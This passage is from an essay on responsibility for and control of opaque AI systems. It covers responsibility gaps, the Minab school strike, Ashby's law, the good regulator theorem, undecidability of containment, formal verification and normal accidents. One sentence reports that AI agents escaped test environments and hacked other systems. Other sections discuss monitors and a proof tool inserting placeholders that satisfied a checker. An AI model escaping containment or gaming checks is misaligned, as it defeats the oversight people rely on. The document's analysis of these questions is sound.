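5. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it works too fast, has information the operator lacks, or is in a place with no expert.
6. Therefore nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be justly responsible for them.

Matthias uses a candle to illustrate how responsibility normally works. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Matthias doesn't think people will give up learning machines, since simpler machines can't do the same work. He therefore expects the responsibility gap to widen until people find a way to deal with it in morality and law.

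His own cases don't all support the conclusion. In one, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this particular delay, but it knew that a lift which learns by trial and error will make errors, and it could have limited how long anyone has to wait. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. Its maker could have limited its speed. In a third, a program diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. They decided which mistakes were worse, and they can give their reasons.

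Matthias anticipates part of this objection. He says it is no use knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work within 1 per cent of their best performance, because that doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't go wrong. But people are often responsible for risks they know only as statistics. A bus company has to inspect its brakes even though it can't predict which ones will fail.

His argument also assumes that the machines keep learning while people use them. Developers of most current language models fix the weights before release, so they can at least test the version that people will use. But they still can't read what it has learned, and people may ask so many different things that the tests leave out most of them. The premises about prediction and inspection therefore still largely apply.

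### Ignorance that people are to blame for

Not knowing what a machine would do is a poor excuse for someone who should have known. The philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He didn't know the danger, but would have if he had read his medical journal. Smith traced the blame back to his earlier failure to read the journal, which she called a "benighting act". A company that skips tests, or picks an opaque program where a short list of rules would do, seems to be in the doctor's position.

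The harder case is a developer who has read all the journals and run every test anyone could think of. Unlike the doctor, she can't cure her ignorance, but she knows about it, because everyone who trains large neural networks knows that nobody can fully understand them. Someone who drives fast in thick fog and hits a cyclist he couldn't see is still to blame for taking the risk, because he could see the fog. In the same way, a developer who releases an opaque system where a mistake could kill people is responsible for that decision, even if she couldn't have foreseen the particular mistake. Matthias leaves room for this in a footnote, where he grants that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

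This answers Matthias in many cases, but not all, because it is sometimes right to take a risk. Suppose the cancer program saves many lives in villages with no pathologist, and its makers were open about its limits. If it then makes a kind of mistake that nobody had reason to expect, it is hard to say what they did wrong. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the delay in radio signals. We don't blame the technician or look for someone else to blame. We call it an accident, and the public bears the cost. Some harms from learning machines may be ordinary accidents of this sort, which are not especially new.

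A different problem arises when many people each contribute a little to a harm. One engineer leaves out a test, a manager shortens the trial period, and a customer ignores a warning. Each fault may be minor, and each person may have reasonably assumed that somebody else was checking. The blame they deserve could add up to much less than people feel the harm calls for. This problem can arise without machine learning, though opaque software makes it harder to work out afterwards whose fault made the difference.

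### Responsibility accepted in advance

Courts have long held some people liable for harm regardless of fault. In the 1860s a Lancashire mill owner, John Rylands, had contractors build a reservoir. They came across disused mine shafts and didn't seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands hadn't known about the shafts, but the House of Lords held him liable in 1868 on the principle that people who bring something dangerous onto their land keep it there at their own risk.

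Lawmakers could treat opaque machines like the reservoir and make whoever deploys one pay for the harm it does, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. This would compensate victims and give companies a reason to be careful, since they couldn't save money by staying ignorant. It would also show that Matthias was too quick to treat moral and legal responsibility together, as he says he will for most purposes, because it may be fair to make Rylands pay even if it would be unfair to blame him.

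But people who lose a child usually want more than an insurer's cheque. They want somebody to explain what happened and admit that it was wrong. Liability also works poorly for the largest harms, because a company that causes a catastrophe will run out of money long before it has paid for the damage.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that people could also accept moral responsibility in advance. Before the military deployed an autonomous weapon, a senior officer would agree to take the blame for whatever it did. If no officer would sign, the military would not deploy it. The advantage is that someone would have to think seriously about the risk beforehand. It is less clear that signing can make an officer blameworthy for something he could not have prevented. He would be to blame for agreeing to deploy a weapon he had no good reason to trust, whether or not he signed.

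### Meaningful human control

Blame and compensation come after the harm, but in 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked how people should design systems so that the gap doesn't open. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had been demanding "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant, and the two proposed two conditions for it. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which had also inspired Matthias's requirement of control.

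The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. For example, a commander has reason not to attack a hospital, so a weapon meets this condition only if it can detect that a building is a hospital and would then not attack it. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible.

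This is more demanding than keeping a human in the loop, because an operator who approves every target without time to look at it meets neither condition. But a system could act on its own for hours and still be under meaningful human control if it reliably followed the right reasons and the right person understood it.

An opaque system makes both conditions hard to meet. Testers can check whether a weapon spares the hospitals they show it, but they may not know whether it has learned to recognise hospitals or only the red crosses on their roofs. It also isn't obvious how much the responsible person has to understand. If she must know how the system reaches its decisions, nobody meets the condition for a large neural network. If she only needs to know how often the system fails and in what circumstances, good testing might be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require her to appreciate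 the system's capabilities and possible effects, which seems closer to the second reading. On that reading, their account closes the gap only where somebody has tested the system in the circumstances in which people will use it.

### The person nearest the accident

Organisations can also fill a gap in responsibility by blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argued that when something goes wrong in an automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

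This happens because automation tends to reduce what operators can do faster than it reduces what others expect of them. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. Investigators criticised the driver but also found that Uber hadn't properly assessed the risks or supervised its operators. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

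The driver did something wrong, so this isn't pure scapegoating. But Uber had given one person the dull task of watching a machine that nearly always worked, which people are known to do badly. Elish's idea is a useful warning about both tracing and accepting responsibility in advance. If the rule only requires a name on the form, a company can usually use the name of an employee with little power.

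### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a July report by the broadcaster KEYT.

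Several points here come from officials describing an unpublished Pentagon investigation. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran could be to blame. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to later Bloomberg reporting, summarised in Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), satellite pictures had for years shown a playground, and walls and entrances that separated the school from the base. Some intelligence analysts noticed these changes, but the main targeting database still listed the site as military. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the review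 also named cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on an AI system, as contributing causes, so its headline overstates what the review reportedly found.

The AI system was Maven, built by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets, and lets planners match them with weapons in minutes rather than hours or days. It also used language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents. With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

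People disagree about Maven's role in the school strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human error. The compound had probably been on a list that analysts compiled over decades and military lawyers reviewed. The same sources thought software that compares old and new satellite pictures might have caught the error. By October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) was citing a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Both accounts could be true, because Maven could have recommended a site that analysts had wrongly listed years before. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September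 2026).

Much of the information needed to blame anyone is still not public. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, but that is only his opinion. The public doesn't know who approved this target, how long they looked at it, or whether anyone asked for a comparison of the images. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Investigators submitted their findings to the military's Central Command in April. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November.

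If the reports are right, Minab isn't a good example of Matthias's gap, because nobody had to understand a neural network to prevent the strike. The crucial mistake was an out-of-date database entry that people could read and correct. Some analysts already had the right information, and an internet search could have revealed the school. The ignorance of whoever approved the target looks much more like that of the doctor who hadn't read his journal. But the fault may lie with people who failed to update the database, or who cut the staff meant to catch such errors, rather than with the person who gave final approval.

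Automation could still have made the mistake more likely. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. If so, it is not surprising that they trusted what was on the screen. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". Lewis's point supports Kroll's view that one should look at what people required of a system before how it works.

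The strike also fails the tracking condition. The planners had an overwhelming reason not to attack a school, but the process they set up couldn't respond to that reason because the relevant fact never reached the database they used. The strike meets the tracing condition only if someone with authority understood how old the data might be and how little time reviewers had. If someone did, that person bears much of the responsibility. If nobody did, those who ordered such a fast campaign are to blame for not finding out.

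It is easy to avoid settling who is responsible by blaming AI, which can't be punished or made to resign, or by blaming "humans" in general. Albergotti's sources did the latter when they pointed to the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They are probably right, but blaming thousands of unnamed people comes close to blaming no one. If the military names one junior analyst, Elish's term "moral crumple zone" may apply.

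### Who gains from talk of runaway machines

In *Have we lost control over AI?* (2026), Alberto Garzón, an economist and former Spanish government minister, thinks that AI companies benefit when people say that AI is out of control. He finds it odd that the people who warn that AI may destroy humanity have the most to gain from developing it, and that their companies' share prices have soared in the meantime. A warning that a product could end the world is also a claim that it is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. And when people imagine AI as Frankenstein's monster, they forget to ask about the people who built it.

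Garzón doesn't accuse the engineers of lying and says he believes they are sincere. He objects that an AI system can act only because someone has given it computers, permissions and goals. If an engineer activates a model that can carry out cyberattacks and doesn't limit the damage it can do, the engineer is responsible, however sophisticated the model is. By this principle, OpenAI and Anthropic are responsible for the agents that, as Reuters reported in December 2026, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Garzón concludes that humanity isn't about to lose control of AI, because a small number of very rich people have had control all along.

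Garzón is right that deploying a system is a decision, and that people remain responsible for it even when the system behaves in ways they didn't foresee. But he is wrong that all of an AI's internal objectives "are programmed in advance". Developers choose what to reward in training, but not everything the network learns from it. So the owners may have complete legal control over a system and still be unable to catch and correct its mistakes in time. Limiting the owners' power, as he recommends, wouldn't solve this problem.

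Profit and secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because builders with little to hide have the same problem. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has published the weights, training data and code of its OLMo language models. Anyone can inspect them, and researchers can trace some of what the models do, but nobody can read the weights and fully explain what the models have learned. An honest laboratory can therefore fail to understand its own system without being lazy or greedy.

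Such a laboratory has a better excuse than a company that hides a simple formula behind talk of complexity, but it is still responsible for what it does next. It can disclose what it doesn't know, limit what the system can do, and refuse to sell it for work in which a mistake would be disastrous. If it sells the system for that work anyway, its admission that it doesn't understand the system counts against it, because it can't claim that it was unaware of the risk.

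## Whether control requires understanding

The case against building incomprehensible systems assumes that people can't reliably notice and correct a system's mistakes unless they understand it. Hillis's farmer looks like a counterexample, since he gets good harvests without knowing much about plant cells. Both sides also appeal to mathematics. Some writers cite theorems from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to argue that controlling a system requires a model of it. Others cite theorems about computation to argue that nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI. The theorems are mostly sound, but they prove less than people often think.

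### Having enough responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated control as a game. After a disturbance, a regulator, either a person or a device, makes one of its possible responses. A table gives the outcome for each combination of disturbance and response, and the regulator's job is to keep the outcome within acceptable limits. Ashby asked how far any regulator could narrow the range of outcomes.

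Suppose that, depending on the weather, a greenhouse would end up anywhere from 0 to 11 degrees too hot, in whole degrees. That makes 12 possible disturbances. The gardener has a cooler with four settings, which lower the temperature by 0, 3, 6 or 9 degrees. She can use it like this:

| Too hot without cooling by | Cooler setting | Too hot in the end by |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 degrees | 0 | 0, 1 or 2 degrees |
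| 3, 4 or 5 degrees | 3 | 0, 1 or 2 degrees |
| 6, 7 or 8 degrees | 6 | 0, 1 or 2 degrees |
| 9, 10 or 11 degrees | 9 | 0, 1 or 2 degrees |

With four settings, the gardener has reduced 12 possible temperatures to three, and nobody could reduce them to two. If there were only two, at least one would have to result from six or more kinds of weather. She would then have to use the same setting for at least two of those kinds, but no setting produces the same temperature in two different kinds of weather.

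By the same reasoning, if there are *r* disturbances and *c* responses, there must be at least *r*/*c* outcomes. Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*. He usually wrote it with logarithms:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses),

where each *V* is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. For the greenhouse, in base 2, this gives 3.58 − 2 = 1.58, which is the logarithm of 3.

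The law assumes that no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. Good insulation would break this assumption, because it might make several kinds of weather feel the same indoors before the gardener did anything. If a response can produce the same outcome from up to *k* disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*). This minimum is also only what a perfect regulator could achieve. The gardener has to know the weather before she chooses a setting, and the settings have to suit the problem. With settings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 degrees, she could still hold the greenhouse to three final temperatures, but on some days it would be 8 degrees too hot.

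Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table and not the properties of any machine. So no invention could get round it, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how a system works. The gardener needs a forecast, four settings and a rule that connects them, but she doesn't have to know why the weather changes or how the cooler works.

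The condition about repeated outcomes helps explain why an off switch is so useful. Switching off a factory press stops it whatever has gone wrong, so one response deals with any number of disturbances. This doesn't work for an aircraft in flight, where stopping the engines is itself a disaster. It also fails if the operator notices the problem too late, as Wiener feared.

Understanding becomes more important as the number of disturbances grows. Ashby considered an economist trying to prevent a slump and a psychotherapist treating a brain as complex as the therapist's own. They can lower their standards or increase their capacity, for instance by hiring staff. Otherwise, Ashby thought, their only hope is to discover a *constraint*, meaning that the disturbances vary less than they seem to. One of his examples was a water bath. Suppose a draught, sunshine or a cold object disturbs it 400 times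 in a year. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 191 digits. But someone who notices that the same three events keep recurring needs only three rules, one for each.

Discovering a constraint is a kind of understanding, though it can be shallow. A supervisor who knows that nearly all of a chatbot's mistakes involve dates can control them by checking the dates, without knowing why the chatbot gets them wrong. If nobody has found such a pattern, the supervisor has to be ready for every kind of mistake. Under Ashby's law, that is hopeless if the chatbot can go wrong in far more ways than the supervisor can respond to. The exception is when stopping the chatbot is a good enough response to any mistake.

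### What a good regulator has to contain

Conant and Ashby (1970) seemed to prove a much stronger claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title is true in the ordinary sense of "model", nobody can control a system well without some working picture of it.

The theorem concerns a system that produces events *S*, a regulator that produces responses *R*, and outcomes *Z* that depend on both. Conant and Ashby counted regulation as best when the outcomes are as predictable as possible. They measured this by entropy,

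*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

For example, suppose sunny, cloudy and wet days are equally likely, and the gardener could get the greenhouse to the right temperature on all of them. On sunny days, though, she tosses a coin to choose between the right setting and a wrong one. She then gets the right temperature five times in six, and the entropy is about 0.65. If she always chose the right setting, it would be zero. More generally, a regulator that produces different outcomes in response to the same event could reduce the entropy by always producing whichever of those outcomes is most common overall. So the best regulators produce only one outcome for each event. They might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but that is a needless complication.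 Conant and Ashby concluded that in the simplest of the best regulators, the event alone determines the response: *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*.

This function is all they meant by a model. They didn't require anyone to have it in mind, and wrote that it might have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". In one of their examples, ice-cold air blows past a cow, and the cow's temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body produces more heat. On their theory, the cow's nervous system models its surroundings, even though neither the cow nor the farmer needs to understand physiology.

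The title is misleading even as a claim about what is inside the regulator. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that *h* can give the same response to every event, in which case the "model" contains no information about the system. By the entropy standard, a thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 350°F is a good regulator. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) called the original paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he had seen in mathematics. He objected that the proof assumes a regulator with perfect information about the system. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) also considers the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in practice.

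An ordinary thermostat may be a better guide to control than the theorem. Richard Kennaway, in a comment on the 2024 post, argued that the theorem doesn't apply to thermostats, because they measure the temperature of the room and not the weather that disturbs it. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, and it works without any information about the walls, the wind or the number of people in the room. Conant and Ashby regarded this kind of regulation as primitive, because an error has to occur before the regulator responds. That hardly matters in a living room, but if a system's first error could be a catastrophe, people need some way of anticipating trouble.

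Other researchers have tried to prove something closer to the original title. Wentworth showed that a regulator must keep a real model if it makes the best possible decisions, stores as little information as possible, and has to choose what to store before later information determines which of many different tasks it faces. Because it can't know which task is coming, it has to store the probability of each possible state of the system, given what it has seen. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its surroundings. An investigator can recover this model from how the agent acts when given different goals. The 2025 proof assumed that the agent could observe everything relevant, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability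 and Stochasticity* (2026) drops that assumption.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop regulates a door, so on this theory an observer could interpret it as having the unchanging belief that the door is somewhere acceptable. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice Conant and Ashby drew from their own theorem, that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model.

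None of these theorems shows that the people in charge must understand the system. The theorems concern what is inside the regulator, which may be a device. Even if a capable AI contains an accurate model of its surroundings, that doesn't give anyone knowledge of the AI. People who want to control the AI could use a monitor that sounds an alarm when something goes wrong, much as a householder uses a thermostat. They would need good reason to trust the monitor, which is much harder to get if the monitor is another large neural network than if it is a thermometer.

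### Programs that nobody can predict in general

A monitor would be most useful if it could tell whether a program would do harm before the program ran. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. This question, known as the *halting problem*, is much simpler than whether a program will do harm. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a library catalogue that predicts whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails if an author looks up the prediction and does the opposite.

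The proof uses the same idea. Suppose a program, H, could always solve the halting problem. Somebody could then write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D runs for ever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and can't exist.

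In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to almost any question about what programs compute. According to *Rice's theorem*, if some programs have a certain kind of behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. For instance, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it ever prints the letter X.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to a machine far more intelligent than any human being. The paper, which a journal published in 2021, contains the following argument:

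1. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and afterwards does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T stops, and otherwise does none.
4. So the checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

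To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that such a machine could run any program on input as complicated as the state of the world. They concluded that nobody could write a program to contain it.

Alfonseca and colleagues define a containment strategy as one that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. A guard who lets nothing through unless he is certain it is safe would fail this definition, because he never lets harm through but also turns away many harmless things. Their proof rules out only a guard who is always safe and never too cautious. Safety inspectors don't usually aim for that, and they accept some false alarms. Alfonseca and colleagues could answer that a machine under such a cautious guard would be useless for epidemics, poverty and climate change, the problems people want it to solve. That may be true, but it concerns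 how much usefulness we would give up for safety and doesn't prove that safety is impossible.

They also illustrated how hard prediction is with "busy beavers". These are tiny programs that, among all those of the same size that eventually stop, write the most symbols. At the time, nobody had settled the question for programs with five internal states, because about 40 of them seemed to run for ever but no one could prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved the remaining cases and published a machine-checked proof that the record holder from 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the winner. People settled the five-state case even though there is still no general method for finding busy beavers.

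### Building only what people can check

Melo and colleagues agree that no one can verify an *arbitrary* AI, but they reply that engineers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. Engineers can start with parts that provably have a desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

A simple neural network without loops does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always stops. If the input consists of *L* binary digits, somebody could in principle check the network's answer to all 2^*L* possible inputs. In practice there are far too many to check, since a message of 100 characters, at eight digits per character, has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the answers with a separate program, which they call a judge. If the judge rejects an answer, the system gives a harmless standard answer instead. An AI agent that keeps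 running a model in a loop might never stop, so they also suggest a fixed limit on its number of steps.

This is a good answer to the claim that the halting problem makes control impossible. But it leaves all the difficulty with the judge, as Melo and colleagues realise. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, they stressed that making a system stop doesn't make it behave well. It only makes the system's behaviour possible to check in principle.

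In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that their solution works only for one fixed system at a time. An AI with general intelligence might rewrite its own program, and a certificate for the current version would not cover the new one. He proves that no procedure can decide, for every such system, whether its next change will preserve its safety. This proof also uses Rice's theorem, applied to the property of remaining safe after a change. He concludes that a certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it does.

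The conclusion goes further than the theorem supports. Gumbau Mezquita assumes a rule for making changes that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, but engineers could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. Imagine a program that rewrites itself every night so that it displays the next whole number. It never stops changing, yet anyone can prove that it will only ever display a number. He regards such restrictions on changes as a sacrifice of generality, and he is right that they have a drawback. An AI might find an excellent improvement and have to give it up because nobody, including the AI, could prove it safe.

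### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Engineers already restrict some programs through formal verification. They write a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program must or must never do. A person or another program then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a proof checker tests every step against fixed rules of logic. The checker can be small enough for experts to examine closely, even if the proof is far too long for anyone to read. Unlike a good track record, the proof covers every case included in its statement, even those that have not yet come up.

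For a long time, proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. But in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (October 2026) described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. These are collections of code that other programmers build into their own software. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it had found.

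These proofs give people a kind of control. If someone tries to prove that a program is safe and fails because of a bug, they have found the bug before it could hurt anybody and can still change the program. An operator might not have time to catch the same bug while the program was running. Engineers who use a verified library don't have to follow the proof. They don't have to understand Claude either, because the checker would reject a faulty step whoever wrote it.

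A month later, a mathematician used the same method on a much harder problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Computer checks also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November, as Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

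People could know that the hypothesis was true without reading all 17 million lines, but someone had to read the statement that Lean had checked, which is only a few lines long. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that equals zero at every negative even number and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all of these other points lie on one particular line. A mathematician has to check that Lean's definitions of the zeta function and the line are the usual ones, and that the proof doesn't assume anything it shouldn't. Without these checks, a person could be sure that Claude had proved something, but not that it was the Riemann hypothesis.

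### What a person still has to understand

Specifying correctly what a program should do can be difficult even when the program is simple. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts a list of names, and specifies only that the result must be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name meets this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The engineer also has to specify that the result contains the same names as the original list, each the same number of times. A proof checker won't detect the omission, because the proof that the program meets the incomplete specification is valid.

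Anyone relying on a proof also has to know whether it covers the way they will use the program. In one of Anthropic's examples, a library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error means that a program reads or writes somewhere in memory that it shouldn't, which attackers can often exploit. An engineer whose product does several things at once, or handles larger inputs, can't assume that the proof covers it. The proof also doesn't show that the library computes the right answers. Even if the proof is correct, the program may fail if the chip is faulty.

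In mathematics, the statement being proved is usually what people care about. For a program that acts in the world, they want to know that it "behaves acceptably", and nobody knows how to turn that into a specification. One reason is that a specification has to use terms the checker can handle, such as a program's numerical inputs and outputs, while people care about things like whether a car will hit a pedestrian. To prove that a neural network recognises every pedestrian, someone would first have to define which arrangements of pixels are pictures of pedestrians. No one can write such a definition, which is why engineers train networks for this job.

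Another reason is that the same output can be acceptable in one situation and not in another. A pest controller and a murderer might ask a chatbot about handling a poison in exactly the same words and get the same instructions. Sometimes people haven't decided what they want, like the bankers whose informal rules the Bank of America's designers could never write down in full.

Getting exactly what one asked for can also be dangerous. Alfonseca and colleagues end with a story that Wiener liked to tell, *The Monkey's Paw* by W. W. Jacobs. A father wishes on a magic paw for £200. A man from his son's employer then tells him that the son has died in the machinery and that the company will pay him £200. The paw granted the wish as stated, so a proof checker would have found no error.

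Engineers can avoid part of the problem by proving something about a simple barrier rather than about the opaque system itself. Suppose a neural network recommends doses for an insulin pump. Nobody can prove that its recommendations are good, but engineers can fairly easily prove that the pump will never deliver more than a certain amount per hour, whatever the network recommends. Doctors have to choose the limit, which requires understanding insulin but not the network. The proof would not rule out too little insulin, which can also kill a diabetic. An engineer who knew about software but not about diabetes might miss this danger.

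People can control a system without understanding how it works if somebody knows what would count as a failure, how to detect it, and what their responses would do. This is easy for a thermostat but takes medical knowledge and some care for an insulin pump. The claim that control requires understanding is most plausible for systems that can act in a very wide range of ways, where nobody can list the possible failures and a mistake could be irreversible. Specifications are also hardest to write for these systems.

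### Losing the people who can check

If AI systems do more of the proving, fewer people may learn to judge the results. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, argues that the United States is letting this happen. He distinguishes proofs, which machines can produce, from mathematical understanding, which people acquire through years of practice. Videos of every operation ever performed wouldn't qualify anyone to do heart surgery, and in his view a library of proofs wouldn't produce people who could tell a profound result from a badly posed question.

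His main example is an AI success. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that confirmed the argument and explained it in terms other mathematicians could use. One team later had an automated system translate the disproof into Lean, but the system lacked some of the necessary number theory and filled the gaps with placeholders that satisfied the checker but proved nothing. A second team completed a translation only by assuming two deep theorems without proof. People who understood the mathematics could see what was missing, but the checker's acceptance of the file would not have revealed it.

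AI systems have improved since Park wrote in July. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed several independent checks in November, so placeholders may not be a problem for long, but his broader point doesn't depend on them. He wants AI systems to put the claims behind important decisions into a form that machines can check. He acknowledges that a valid proof may still rest on false premises or answer the wrong question, so somebody has to notice when that happens.

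Park's evidence that the supply of such people is shrinking mostly concerns money and university places. Congress rejected most of the administration's proposed cuts to the National Science Foundation, but the foundation still withdrew more than $14 million in grants already promised to mathematics programmes. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. These are worrying signs, but they don't show how many experts a country needs. A few dozen may be enough to check the statement of a famous theorem. Checking specifications for hospitals, banks and power stations would take many more, and more funding for pure mathematics would provide only some of them, because most would have to know about medicine, banking or electricity as well as logic.

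Gumbau Mezquita argues that using AI to do this checking only moves the problem, because an AI capable of auditing any other AI would be just as hard to verify, and so would the one that audited it. That is true if people want a guarantee, but a second AI could be very useful without providing one. For example, it might point out that the insulin pump's specification omits the danger of too low a dose, which a doctor could confirm immediately. If the hospital no longer had anyone who could confirm this, the hospital would have to decide whether to trust the second AI on its track record, as it would have done with the first.

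## What accidents in complex systems show

A fixed limit on an insulin pump works because somebody foresaw the danger. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, the American sociologist Charles Perrow came to believe that in some systems nobody can foresee the worst failures. If he was right, people will sometimes lose control of such systems however careful they are, and the record of accidents in machines, markets and power grids should show it.

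### Normal accidents

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Other instruments suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow as writing that "the system caused the accident, not the operators."

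Perrow thought that two properties made a system prone to such accidents. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that people can't immediately understand. The other is *tight coupling*, which lets trouble spread faster than people can step in. A university is complex, but if two departments book the same lecture hall, there is time to sort it out. When a system has both properties, its operators face a problem they have never seen and have no time to work it out. Perrow also thought that no organisation could be set up to handle both, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tight coupling requires strict procedures that everyone follows at once.

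Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the system's design, not because they happen often. Adding safety devices may not help, since each new device is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. He concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

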